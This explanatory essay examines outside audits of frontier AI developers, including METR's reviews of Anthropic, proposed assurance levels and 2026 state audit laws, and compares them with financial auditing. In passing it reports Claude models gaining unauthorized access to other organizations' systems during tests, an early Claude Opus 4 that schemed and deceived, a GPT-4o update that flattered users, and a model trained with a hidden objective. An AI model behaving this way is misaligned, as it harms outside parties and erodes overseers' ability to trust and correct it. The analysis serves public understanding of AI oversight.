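METR published two documents on November 5, both based on much wider access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second finding is much less comforting, but it is compatible with the first because a useful warning comes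 before the danger.

Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous Risk Report, and it disclosed the change. Auditors expect the same of a company that changes its accounting rules, which makes its accounts harder to compare from year to year. Still, Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it and made the first judgment about whether its models met it.

The companion document assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in this assessment that METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

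Investors don't see an auditor's working papers either, so redaction alone doesn't make this a poor audit. But regulators inspect those papers, and auditing standards set out how much evidence an opinion needs, whereas no outside body with a similar role inspects METR's files. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment between interpretations as well as its accuracy in reporting facts.

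Cotra argues that readers should not have to do this. She thinks they should trust evaluators not to lie, but should see enough evidence to check their judgment on hard scientific questions. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, and a company could hire the friendly one without their noticing. The November assessment met her standard for METR's conclusions but not for most of the evidence behind them.

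### What METR's agreement tells a reader

| Review | What METR worked from | Rating of the risk | Assessment of Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal files, interviews | Agreed: very low | Mostly adequate, three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Report with five extra passages, answers to questions | Agreed: very low but not negligible | Several weak supporting claims |
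| May 2026 | Report, nonpublic material, METR's own tests | Agreed: very low | Did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Best guess: low | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed: low | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

A reader who saw only the third column would think little had happened in a year. The word "agree" describes both a review based on reading one document and a review based on weeks of access to internal data, and accountants would probably want different wording for the two. METR states its access and the terms near the top of each 2026 review, so a careful reader can work out roughly how much assurance it gives. But METR doesn't give its reviews a standard grade, which the proposed AI Assurance Levels would provide.

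The ratings are also vague. Neither Anthropic nor its reviewers gave "low" or "very low" a number in these verdicts, and METR used both for the same conclusion in October 2025, writing "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. The difference can matter a lot. According to the Claude model's review, people inside Anthropic disagreed over moving from one to the other in 2026.

METR's 2025 grading scale could also hide a bad argument. A claim was graded "critical" only if a flaw was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. If a company argued badly for something METR knew to be true from its own tests, the worst possible grade was "non-critical", because METR would still agree with the conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 report was close to this case, and readers learned how weak its argument was because METR said so directly.

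Financial auditors can also sometimes properly accept a figure while criticizing the records behind it. If a company's records of a bank balance are a mess but the bank confirms the figure, the auditor has good evidence that the figure is right. A risk report, however, also shows how a company looks for danger, and the company will use similar methods on its next model. METR's criticism of the argument is therefore more informative about the future than its agreement with the rating.

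### Signs of a real check

The best evidence that METR's reviews were more than a ritual is the specific faults they found. A reviewer who only wanted to look thorough would be unlikely to notice one blank survey response or to tell the public that the client's report was inadequate. METR wrote its harshest assessments about Anthropic even though the company could have stopped giving it access and, in October 2026, could have blocked publication. Gyges's objection that METR has no authority over Anthropic still stands, but METR has used its freedom to criticize the company.

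Preparing for outside review also led Anthropic to find an incident that METR had not pointed out. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An audit can lead to such discoveries even if the auditor's own tests find nothing, because the company has to gather its records first.

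Other features of the reviews would look much the same if the process were a ritual. A developer with little interest in safety could commission a review, answer dozens of questions, fix the wording the reviewer disliked and publish a shorter list of issues. It could also report that the reviewer had agreed five times out of five. That record is weak evidence either way. If the rounds were independent and METR were willing to reject 40% of such reports, it would still agree five times in a row about 8% of the time, while a reviewer who never disagreed would always produce this record.

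Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment is also hard to interpret. METR had criticized the company's reasoning in March and May, and the rating rose in August. But the models had become more capable by then, so the rating might have risen without any outside review. The long list of lapses in the same report is better evidence of good faith. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes them, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behavior, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Companies seldom disclose such lapses to look good, though a reputation for candor also has commercial value.

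METR's reviews vary in independence. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 published in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed all this, but someone who sees its name in the system card could easily assume that the text was as independent as the May review.

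The reviews were also late, which matters more for AI models than for financial accounts for a year that has ended. METR's October and November reviews covered models from July, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then.

### Outside review at other developers

One developer and one reviewer can't represent the industry. Anthropic chose to publish reports and invite criticism of them, so its record is probably weak evidence about companies that did neither. METR has also worked with other developers, mostly on single models or on questions that concern several companies. It used a similar checklist in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, and METR (2025) assessed the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it in November 2025. METR (2026) also lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

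The early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI comes closest to comparing developers. METR wrote a public report and a private one for each company. In August, METR also published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, says METR explained its methods but withheld its prompts and code. She says a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Few readers of the November assessment of Anthropic could interpret its findings about as well as the people who worked on it.

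## What happens after an adverse finding

In May 2026, METR said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic drafted changes, but no rule required it to, and it could have kept selling the model without them.

An audit protects outsiders when a bad result leads someone to act differently. Suppose a company saves $5 million a year by skipping a safety procedure. An audit finds the breach with probability d, somebody acts on the finding with probability a, and the company then loses L. The expected cost of skipping the procedure is

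d × a × L

With d = 0.5, a = 0.8 and L = $20 million, the company can expect to lose $8 million if it doesn't follow the procedure, so following it is cheaper. If a drops to 0.1, the expected loss falls to $1 million, and an auditor who never missed a breach would raise it only to $2 million. Better auditing can't make up for a regulator or investor who ignores the result. Some companies want to know their own faults and will fix them without any threat, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones.

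### How a bad opinion hurts in finance

A financial auditor who can't give a clean opinion has three alternatives. A qualified opinion means that the accounts are fair except for a stated problem, an adverse opinion means that they are not fair, and a disclaimer means that the auditor can't tell. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally doesn't accept accounts with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so a listed American company that gets either has failed to file proper accounts, and the stock exchange may eventually remove its shares. Many loan agreements also require a clean opinion, so anything else can allow the bank to demand repayment.

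Investors also react to auditors' warnings. In 2010 the accounting scholars Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams reported that share prices fell when American companies disclosed an auditor's doubts about their survival, and fell more when the warning put the company in breach of a loan agreement.

An auditor can also resign. A listed American company must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor, who writes a letter saying whether the company's account is right. Under a 1995 law, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act that managers won't deal with must report it to the board. The board has one business day to tell the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC the report. EY's refusal to sign Wirecard's accounts was enough to bring the company down.

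Because these consequences are severe, managers usually correct the accounts before the auditor signs, which is partly why adverse opinions on listed companies are rare. But the severity also gives auditors a reason to stay quiet, because warning that a company may fail can scare off its lenders and cause the failure.

### Whom the auditor answers to

Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, sharply limited when people who lose money by relying on a bad audit can sue the auditor. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. According to Quimbee's *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, the auditors knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to banks and other creditors. Ultramares relied on it to lend Stern money and lost money as a result.

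New York's highest court ruled that Ultramares could not sue the auditors for carelessness alone, because they owed a duty of care only to the client that hired them. Cardozo feared that otherwise one slip would expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The auditors still owed everyone else honesty, and the court allowed a new trial for fraud because a jury could infer from very careless work that they had not really believed their own certificate. Many American states have since extended the duty of care to limited groups that the auditor knows will rely on the report, but few extend it to every investor.

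The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in the electronics company Fidelity and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had made a loss. The judges held that the law requires audits so that shareholders as a body can oversee the directors, and that the auditors owed no duty to someone using the accounts to decide whether to buy shares.

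Between these two cases, the US Supreme Court described auditors in much grander terms. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the tax authorities wanted the working papers of the auditor Arthur Young, whose general counsel had named the expectation gap ten years earlier. Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Court that the papers had no special protection. He wrote that an auditor, unlike a lawyer, who is a client's loyal adviser, has a "public responsibility transcending any employment relationship" and a "public watchdog" function. POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie* quotes this passage.

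The ruling helped the government get documents but gave investors no new right to sue. Someone who read the opinion might reasonably expect a remedy if an auditor failed as a watchdog, but under *Ultramares* or *Caparo* would usually have none. The Securities Act of 1933 gives American investors more protection by letting buyers of newly issued securities sue the auditor over false audited accounts in the offering documents. The auditor can avoid liability only by proving that it investigated reasonably.

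Advocates of AI audits sometimes assume a stronger threat than this. In Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Bruce Barcott compares AI auditors to accounting firms and writes that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, citing Arthur Andersen. But Andersen collapsed around the time of its criminal conviction for destroying Enron documents, a conviction the Supreme Court later overturned, and EY survived its failures at Wirecard.

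This suggests that AI evaluators face even less risk of liability to outsiders. An evaluator under contract to a developer would owe a duty of care mainly to the developer, and someone later harmed by the model would probably meet Cardozo's objection. Far more people might rely on a statement about a widely used model than saw Stern's balance sheet.

### Which AI audits lead to accountability

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultants and civil society groups. They define an audit more broadly than accountants do, as any independent assessment meant to hold someone to account. They looked for consequences such as product recalls, redesigns, bans and policy changes, and found that only a fairly small share of the audits led to the accountability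 the auditors wanted.

Birhane and colleagues distinguish auditors who have a contract with the company they audit from those who don't. Auditors with a contract get access, but they typically work to limit the company's liability or test its compliance. Auditors without one can choose their targets, but they struggle to get information and risk retaliation.

An audit without a contract or legal power can still have an effect. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female, and published the error rates. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. About a year later, Buolamwini and Raji, a co-author of the Birhane survey, repeated the test. All three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7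 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

The companies were not assigned at random, so other causes are possible, but the comparison suggests that public embarrassment had an effect. Conditions were favorable because outsiders could buy access to the software, the right answers were known, and the companies could fix the fault without giving up the product. None of this holds for a finding that a frontier model might help someone make a weapon or might be deceiving its developer.

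### Has an evaluation ever stopped a release?

Some campaigners against extinction risk argue that outside evaluation has never forced a developer to block, delay or restrict a model. They say evaluation can protect the public only if rules require companies to submit to outside tests and require somebody to act on alarming results. They also object that evaluators put the burden of proof in the wrong place, since a company may release its model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

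The nearest counter-example seems to be Claude Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version after further training. Brundage and colleagues reported that government testers have also found faults that developers then fixed. So outside testers have changed what reached the public, but Anthropic could have ignored Apollo's advice.

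Developers sometimes ignore doubts, at least from their own testers. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered people excessively.

There seems to be no public case of an outside evaluator stopping a release against a developer's wishes. In finance, adverse opinions could be rare because companies correct their accounts to avoid one. That explanation doesn't apply to AI, because a developer can release a model with no outside opinion, as Anthropic did when it skipped the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5.1. A developer might still shelve a model after a bad result, but the public would probably not hear of it.

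Defenders of evaluation reply that lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to perform. On this view, evaluators are building methods and organizations that a law can later make compulsory. Defenders also point to American drug regulation, which Congress strengthened in stages.

Frances Kelsey's work at the Food and Drug Administration illustrates both arguments. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete and held it up until doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. She needed scientific methods to judge the company's evidence, which supports the defenders' argument. She also needed a 1938 law that kept the drug off the market while her questions went unanswered, and no AI evaluator in the United States has a similar power.

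### What the 2026 laws require

Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers. The requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

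From January 2028 these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of what it publishes and all other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

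The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must describe the kind of information it redacted and explain why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the law allows redactions even when they ask for access to the report. The attorney general, who decides whether to sue, may therefore start with little more than the public has, although an investigation could presumably obtain the redacted material.

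An adverse report doesn't by itself require the developer to withdraw a model, fix the fault by a deadline or undergo another audit before the next year's. But a developer violates the Act if it fails to follow its own framework, so the attorney general could use the report as evidence in a suit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue. People harmed by a model can't sue under the Act, but it doesn't affect their rights under other laws.

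California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors rather than developers. The first, whose enacted text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". It explicitly does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, "the fact that an audit has been performed" to one of the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive. This wording does not mention the audit's result. A developer that expects a good result has a reason to pay for an audit, and one that expects a bad result can skip the audit to avoid creating evidence against itself.

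Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have protected developers of certified models in such lawsuits, at first with a complete defense and later with a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The drafts would also have required the certifying body to decertify models that didn't meet its requirements. Legislators dropped both the legal protection and the decertification requirement.

Starting in 2029, the second law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), prohibits anyone from selling or conducting certain AI audits without registering with the state. It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must report deficiencies and gaps in the evidence they received, but they send the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Only the auditor faces a sanction: removal from the registry and referral to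 the attorney general. Outsiders can report an auditor's misconduct, but they will find it hard to recognize a bad audit without access to the report.

Virginia's law requires no audits. The bill would originally have created licenses for verification organizations (VPAP, *HB797*, 2026), but the enacted version ordered a commission to study the idea and report by November 1, 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The advocacy group Fathom (2026) still called the legislation "landmark" when it announced the signing.

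California's earlier law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require an audit. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules, while delay could leave people exposed.

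The European Union has the strongest sanctions. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. The companies also send their safety reports to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act duties behind the code are mandatory. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

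| Law | What it requires | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions | Nothing automatic, but a possible fine for breaking the framework |
| California SB 813 | No audit; the state sets criteria for auditors | No rule on publishing results | Nothing automatic; an audit may count as evidence in a lawsuit |
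| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029 | The company under audit | Nothing for the company |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study | Legislators receive the study | Not applicable |
| California SB 53 | A public framework and incident reports | The public sees the framework, the state receives incident reports | A fine for breaking the framework |
| EU AI Act and code | Risk assessment, usually with outside evaluators for signatories | The AI Office | The Commission can fine the company or restrict the model |

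### Reassurance before safety

Lawmakers have presented audits partly as a way to make people trust AI. In *AB 1405* (2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that third-party audits arose "to sow trust". MeriTalk reported that the Illinois governor's office called the state's law the strongest AI accountability framework in the country.

Illinois's law requires a large developer to publish summaries of its own risk assessments before release, and the yearly audit checks whether the company followed its own framework. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* wrongly reported that the law forces companies to prove their most powerful systems safe before the public can use them, so an expectation gap has opened well before the first audit.

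The law may also reward vague promises. A developer that promises to "consider appropriate testing" can hardly break that promise, so it runs less risk of a fine than one that promises to have 20 outside experts test every model, though both could get a clean audit. The Act limits this somewhat by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. But it sets no minimum for how demanding the first version must be, much as New York City's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio.

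There is a reasonable case against harsher consequences for now. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. If a bad score automatically blocked a release, faulty tests would keep some safe models off the market, and auditors might soften their findings, as accountants may do when a warning could ruin a client. This argument is much weaker for compliance audits. An auditor can usually tell whether a company ran the tests it promised, and the penalty for failing to run them need not depend on the science of evaluation.

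A published audit can also hurt a company in ways the Act doesn't mention. Customers and insurers may read it, and a developer selling shares might have to disclose a serious deviation to investors, who have stronger rights to sue than the public does. These pressures would probably matter more to a large developer than a $1 million fine, but only if the auditor is willing to report the deviation clearly and the redactions don't hide it.

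In Gujarat, auditors, plants and the regulator all came to distrust audits that the regulator never used, so audits without consequences may not reassure people for long. People who never see how the audits work could still stay reassured for years. In Illinois, the reassurance began when the governor signed the law in July 2026, but no auditor has to examine a developer under it until 2028.

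## Ways to make audits say what they mean

People can trust an audit too much because its report is misleading, because its standard requires too little, or because the auditor did poor work. Reformers have proposed remedies for each fault, and nearly all of them add something, such as a longer report, a grade or a second checker. Power warned that people who lose faith in one check tend to demand another without asking whether the first could have found anything. A useful remedy would help somebody find problems, or at least let readers judge how thoroughly the auditors looked for them.

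### Longer audit reports

For decades, an auditor's report on a company was about a page of standard wording. Regulators have lengthened it several times. Britain added an explanation of auditors' and directors' responsibilities in 1993, and an international standard made a similar change from 2007. Since 2013, auditors of large British companies have also had to describe the main risks they dealt with, which international standards call "key audit matters". An airline's auditor might write that the value of the aircraft depends on an estimate of resale prices, and explain how the audit team tested it.

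These changes target the reasonableness gap, on the assumption that readers who know what an auditor did will stop expecting more than an audit can do. The studies in Quick's review give this assumption limited support. The 1993 British wording made the purpose of an audit clearer, but bankers and analysts still found it vague about fraud. In a 2012 experiment, German auditors and users of accounts read a summary of a company's accounts with either the old report or the longer one. The longer report did not bring the two groups closer to agreement on auditors' responsibilities.

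Key audit matters may do more to narrow the expectation gap. A 2019 study by Steven Kachelmeier and colleagues found that disclosing one made readers think the audit gave less assurance and that the auditor was less responsible. The gap narrowed because readers expected less, which benefits auditors, who had done no extra checking. Still, readers can use the disclosure, as when a bank learns that an airline's fleet is hard to value and lends less against it. Quick warns that readers may mistake a key audit matter for a qualified opinion.

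The evidence from stock markets is mixed. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) found that the longer reports had no significant effect on investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality, perhaps because investors already knew about the risks. But *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors?* studied the same reforms and found a significant fall in information asymmetry (the advantage that better-informed investors have over the rest). The fall was largest at companies about which investors already had less information. The reforms also changed the reports of companies' audit committees, so the auditors' reports may not account for all of the fall. If longer reports help most when outsiders have little information, they could matter more for AI developers than for large listed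 companies.

### Audit cards

*Audit Cards*, the 2025 paper that found AI rules give little guidance on reporting, offers a template that could fill part of the deficient-standards gap. Evaluators using it state who they are, what they tested and how, what access, time and computing power they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also give their reasons, assumptions and limitations.

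The researchers compared the template with 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators.

| Information | Reports that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing power or time | 7 |
| Some form of review | 6 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| Selection, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
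| What would make the findings obsolete | 0 |

Even the three reports that covered selection or contracts mostly described the people hired for a human comparison group, not the evaluators. Only two of 21 governance frameworks called for details of access, and none of the six companies' own policies did.

Reporting has improved since then. METR's 2026 reviews describe the access it had and the terms it worked under. Brundage and colleagues point to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, that covers who the evaluators are, the scope of their work, and any limits on their access or on publication.

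Nobody seems to have tested whether audit cards change what readers believe. Experts the researchers interviewed said policymakers have little time or technical background and read evaluation reports only at a high level. The scoring is also open to Power's objection, because a report earns full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed the work and explains why. A complete card can therefore accompany a poor evaluation. The card helps most when an entry such as "three days, safeguards always on" gives readers a reason to discount a clean result.

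A report template can also guide the audit work. Kim and colleagues combined interviews, a rubric for rating each stage of a system's development, and a report format based on accounting. They tried this method on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. However, they were testing their own method on only two systems, and they describe the evidence as early.

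### Stated levels of confidence

Readers can distinguish between levels of assurance. Quick cites a 1998 Australian experiment in which users saw less assurance in review reports than in audit reports. In a 2014 German survey, the public did not know how much assurance an audit gives, and even auditors were not fully familiar with "reasonable assurance". The results suggested that stating the level of assurance in the report could narrow the expectation gap.

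Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers. The costs in the table are their very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests several versions of a model from outside and sees a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000–$600,000 |
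| AAL-2 | Months; sees some of the model's internals, samples of training logs and full safety documents, and interviews staff | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | The company's own test results held up when the auditor repeated them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to every model and the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
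| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by separate teams | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The levels are meant to rule out what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor's conclusion is true of what they examined but not of the company as a whole. An auditor might clear a developer's main product while staff use a riskier model internally, or approve the product's security while thieves copy the model from a poorly guarded training system. Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud.

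Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, for three reasons:

- **Completeness.** The auditor must know that nothing important is missing, but an employee can carry a model out of a data center on a USB stick. Tracking how a company used all its chips could limit the room for a secret training run, and rewards for whistleblowers could help too, but the technical methods are immature.
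- **Secrecy.** The evidence that would convince outsiders is often what the company most needs to protect. Cryptographic proofs could let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but they are still too slow for practical use at scale.
- **Change.** The auditor must keep watching, because one small adjustment can undo a finding.

They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Judging by their criteria, METR's team at Anthropic has two features of AAL-3, ongoing access and funding from outside Anthropic, but lacks an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit.

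There is some direct evidence that access affects what auditors find. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed.

However, the levels grade how much an auditor could see and verify, not whether any test could have found the problem. An auditor with full access still has a detection risk close to 1 for a hidden motive that no known method can reveal. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this limit by listing unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. A developer that advertises "AAL-3" without mentioning this limit could create a wider expectation gap than one with no grade. The paper lists what each level cannot detect, and it would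 help if auditors printed that list next to the grade.

### Findings that expire

Because developers keep changing their systems, an audit finding can go out of date within weeks. Readers can reasonably expect to hear when a finding no longer holds, but rules seldom require this, so the problem is also part of the deficient-standards gap.

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and method of access. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until somebody reviewed it. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters like governance once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they arose, and monitor the model's behavior automatically.

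Aviation regulators already require a company to seek a change to its approval when it no longer meets its conditions. But this rule depends on proper review of the change. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Davis and colleagues, one cause was that updated control software had gone into service without adequate review.

Nobody has agreed how large a change to an AI system must be to invalidate its audit certificate. If a developer made a change that large every week and the auditor needed three weeks to check each one, the certificate would never be valid. Small changes would therefore need automatic checks, which outsiders can't yet do well. They may be able to detect altered weights from a model's answers, but there is little research on detecting changes to filters or to the developer's standing instructions to the model. Methods for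 auditing whole systems are also mostly untried. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on the subject, and about two thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

Until detection improves, auditors must rely on developers to report their own changes, and a developer could keep its certificate by not reporting them. A fixed end date avoids this problem because the finding lapses, for example after 90 days, whatever the developer discloses.

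### Standards that name the work

Vague standards let weak audits comply, as Jin and colleagues showed for DNA software. The DNA standard required laboratories to "address" precision, meaning how much results vary between runs. The Palm Beach laboratory did not measure this for the software version it was about to use, and relied partly on its study of an older version. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards name who must do each task, the minimum they must do, and any earlier step the task depends on. They also advise drafters to work out the least an audit could do to satisfy each clause.

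The last column of the table below applies their advice by inference, and the third row extends it to frontier AI.

| Vague clause | How an organization could comply | Clause that names the work |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider the effect" of wrong estimates | Write a paragraph about them | The laboratory shall repeat its tests using its analysts' own estimates and publish the error rates |
| Test samples that represent the intended range | Pick convenient samples | The laboratory shall first list the types of sample it will accept, then test each type |
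| Use "state-of-the-art" evaluations | Run a popular benchmark | The developer shall state in advance which result would cross its threshold, and the evaluator shall report the tools, time and number of attempts |

Detailed rules also have risks. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies will optimize for any metric that becomes a target, and that standards usually take years to update while AI changes within months. A developer might run only the listed tests, which would be an example of what Power called colonization. New York's hiring law shows that a precise formula can also measure the wrong thing.

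Jin and colleagues reply that a standard can be strict about some things and flexible about others. It needn't set the acceptable error rate, but it should require the laboratory to set one that its results could fail to meet. For AI, this would mean letting evaluators choose their tests but requiring them to commit to their questions and criteria before they see the results, as scientists do when they preregister a study. Jin and colleagues also want to involve people who don't use the standard themselves, such as defense lawyers, because laboratories will naturally ask for flexibility.

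Better standards narrow the gap only if auditors follow them. In surveys by Porter and colleagues, which Quick summarizes, new auditing standards narrowed the deficient-standards gap in both Britain and New Zealand. But the deficient-performance gap narrowed in Britain, where regulators were monitoring auditors more strictly, and widened in New Zealand.

### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, the PCAOB inspects the largest auditors of listed companies every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and study the files. Their most serious public finding, known as Part I.A, means that the firm signed an opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right. The PCAOB keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

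The table shows the share of inspected audits by the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) that had a Part I.A finding. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), and the last comes from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
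|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Smaller firms did much worse. Flook gives 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected.

The fall to 8% could mean better audits or a weaker inspector. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds that the fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. The figure would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued. The article also notes that the four reports' dates were spread over nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. Firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC, which oversees the board, to remove findings.

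The PCAOB has been under pressure. The SEC replaced all but one of its board members, and Canadian Accountant reported a 9% budget cut after an attempt to abolish the PCAOB. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026), the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five afterward.

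The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) gives the industry's view that the firms have made real progress in fixing earlier problems. The rates at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that inspectors had not stopped finding faults in general, though they may have gone easier on the biggest firms. Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the inspection process confidential, and the blog post is admittedly speculative. Power's objection is strongest here, since the PCAOB exists because investors could not judge auditors' work, and they can't judge the PCAOB's work either.

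Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a nonprofit that would set standards subject to final government approval, accredit auditors, examine their work, and have the power to fine them or revoke their credentials. To prevent capture, several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

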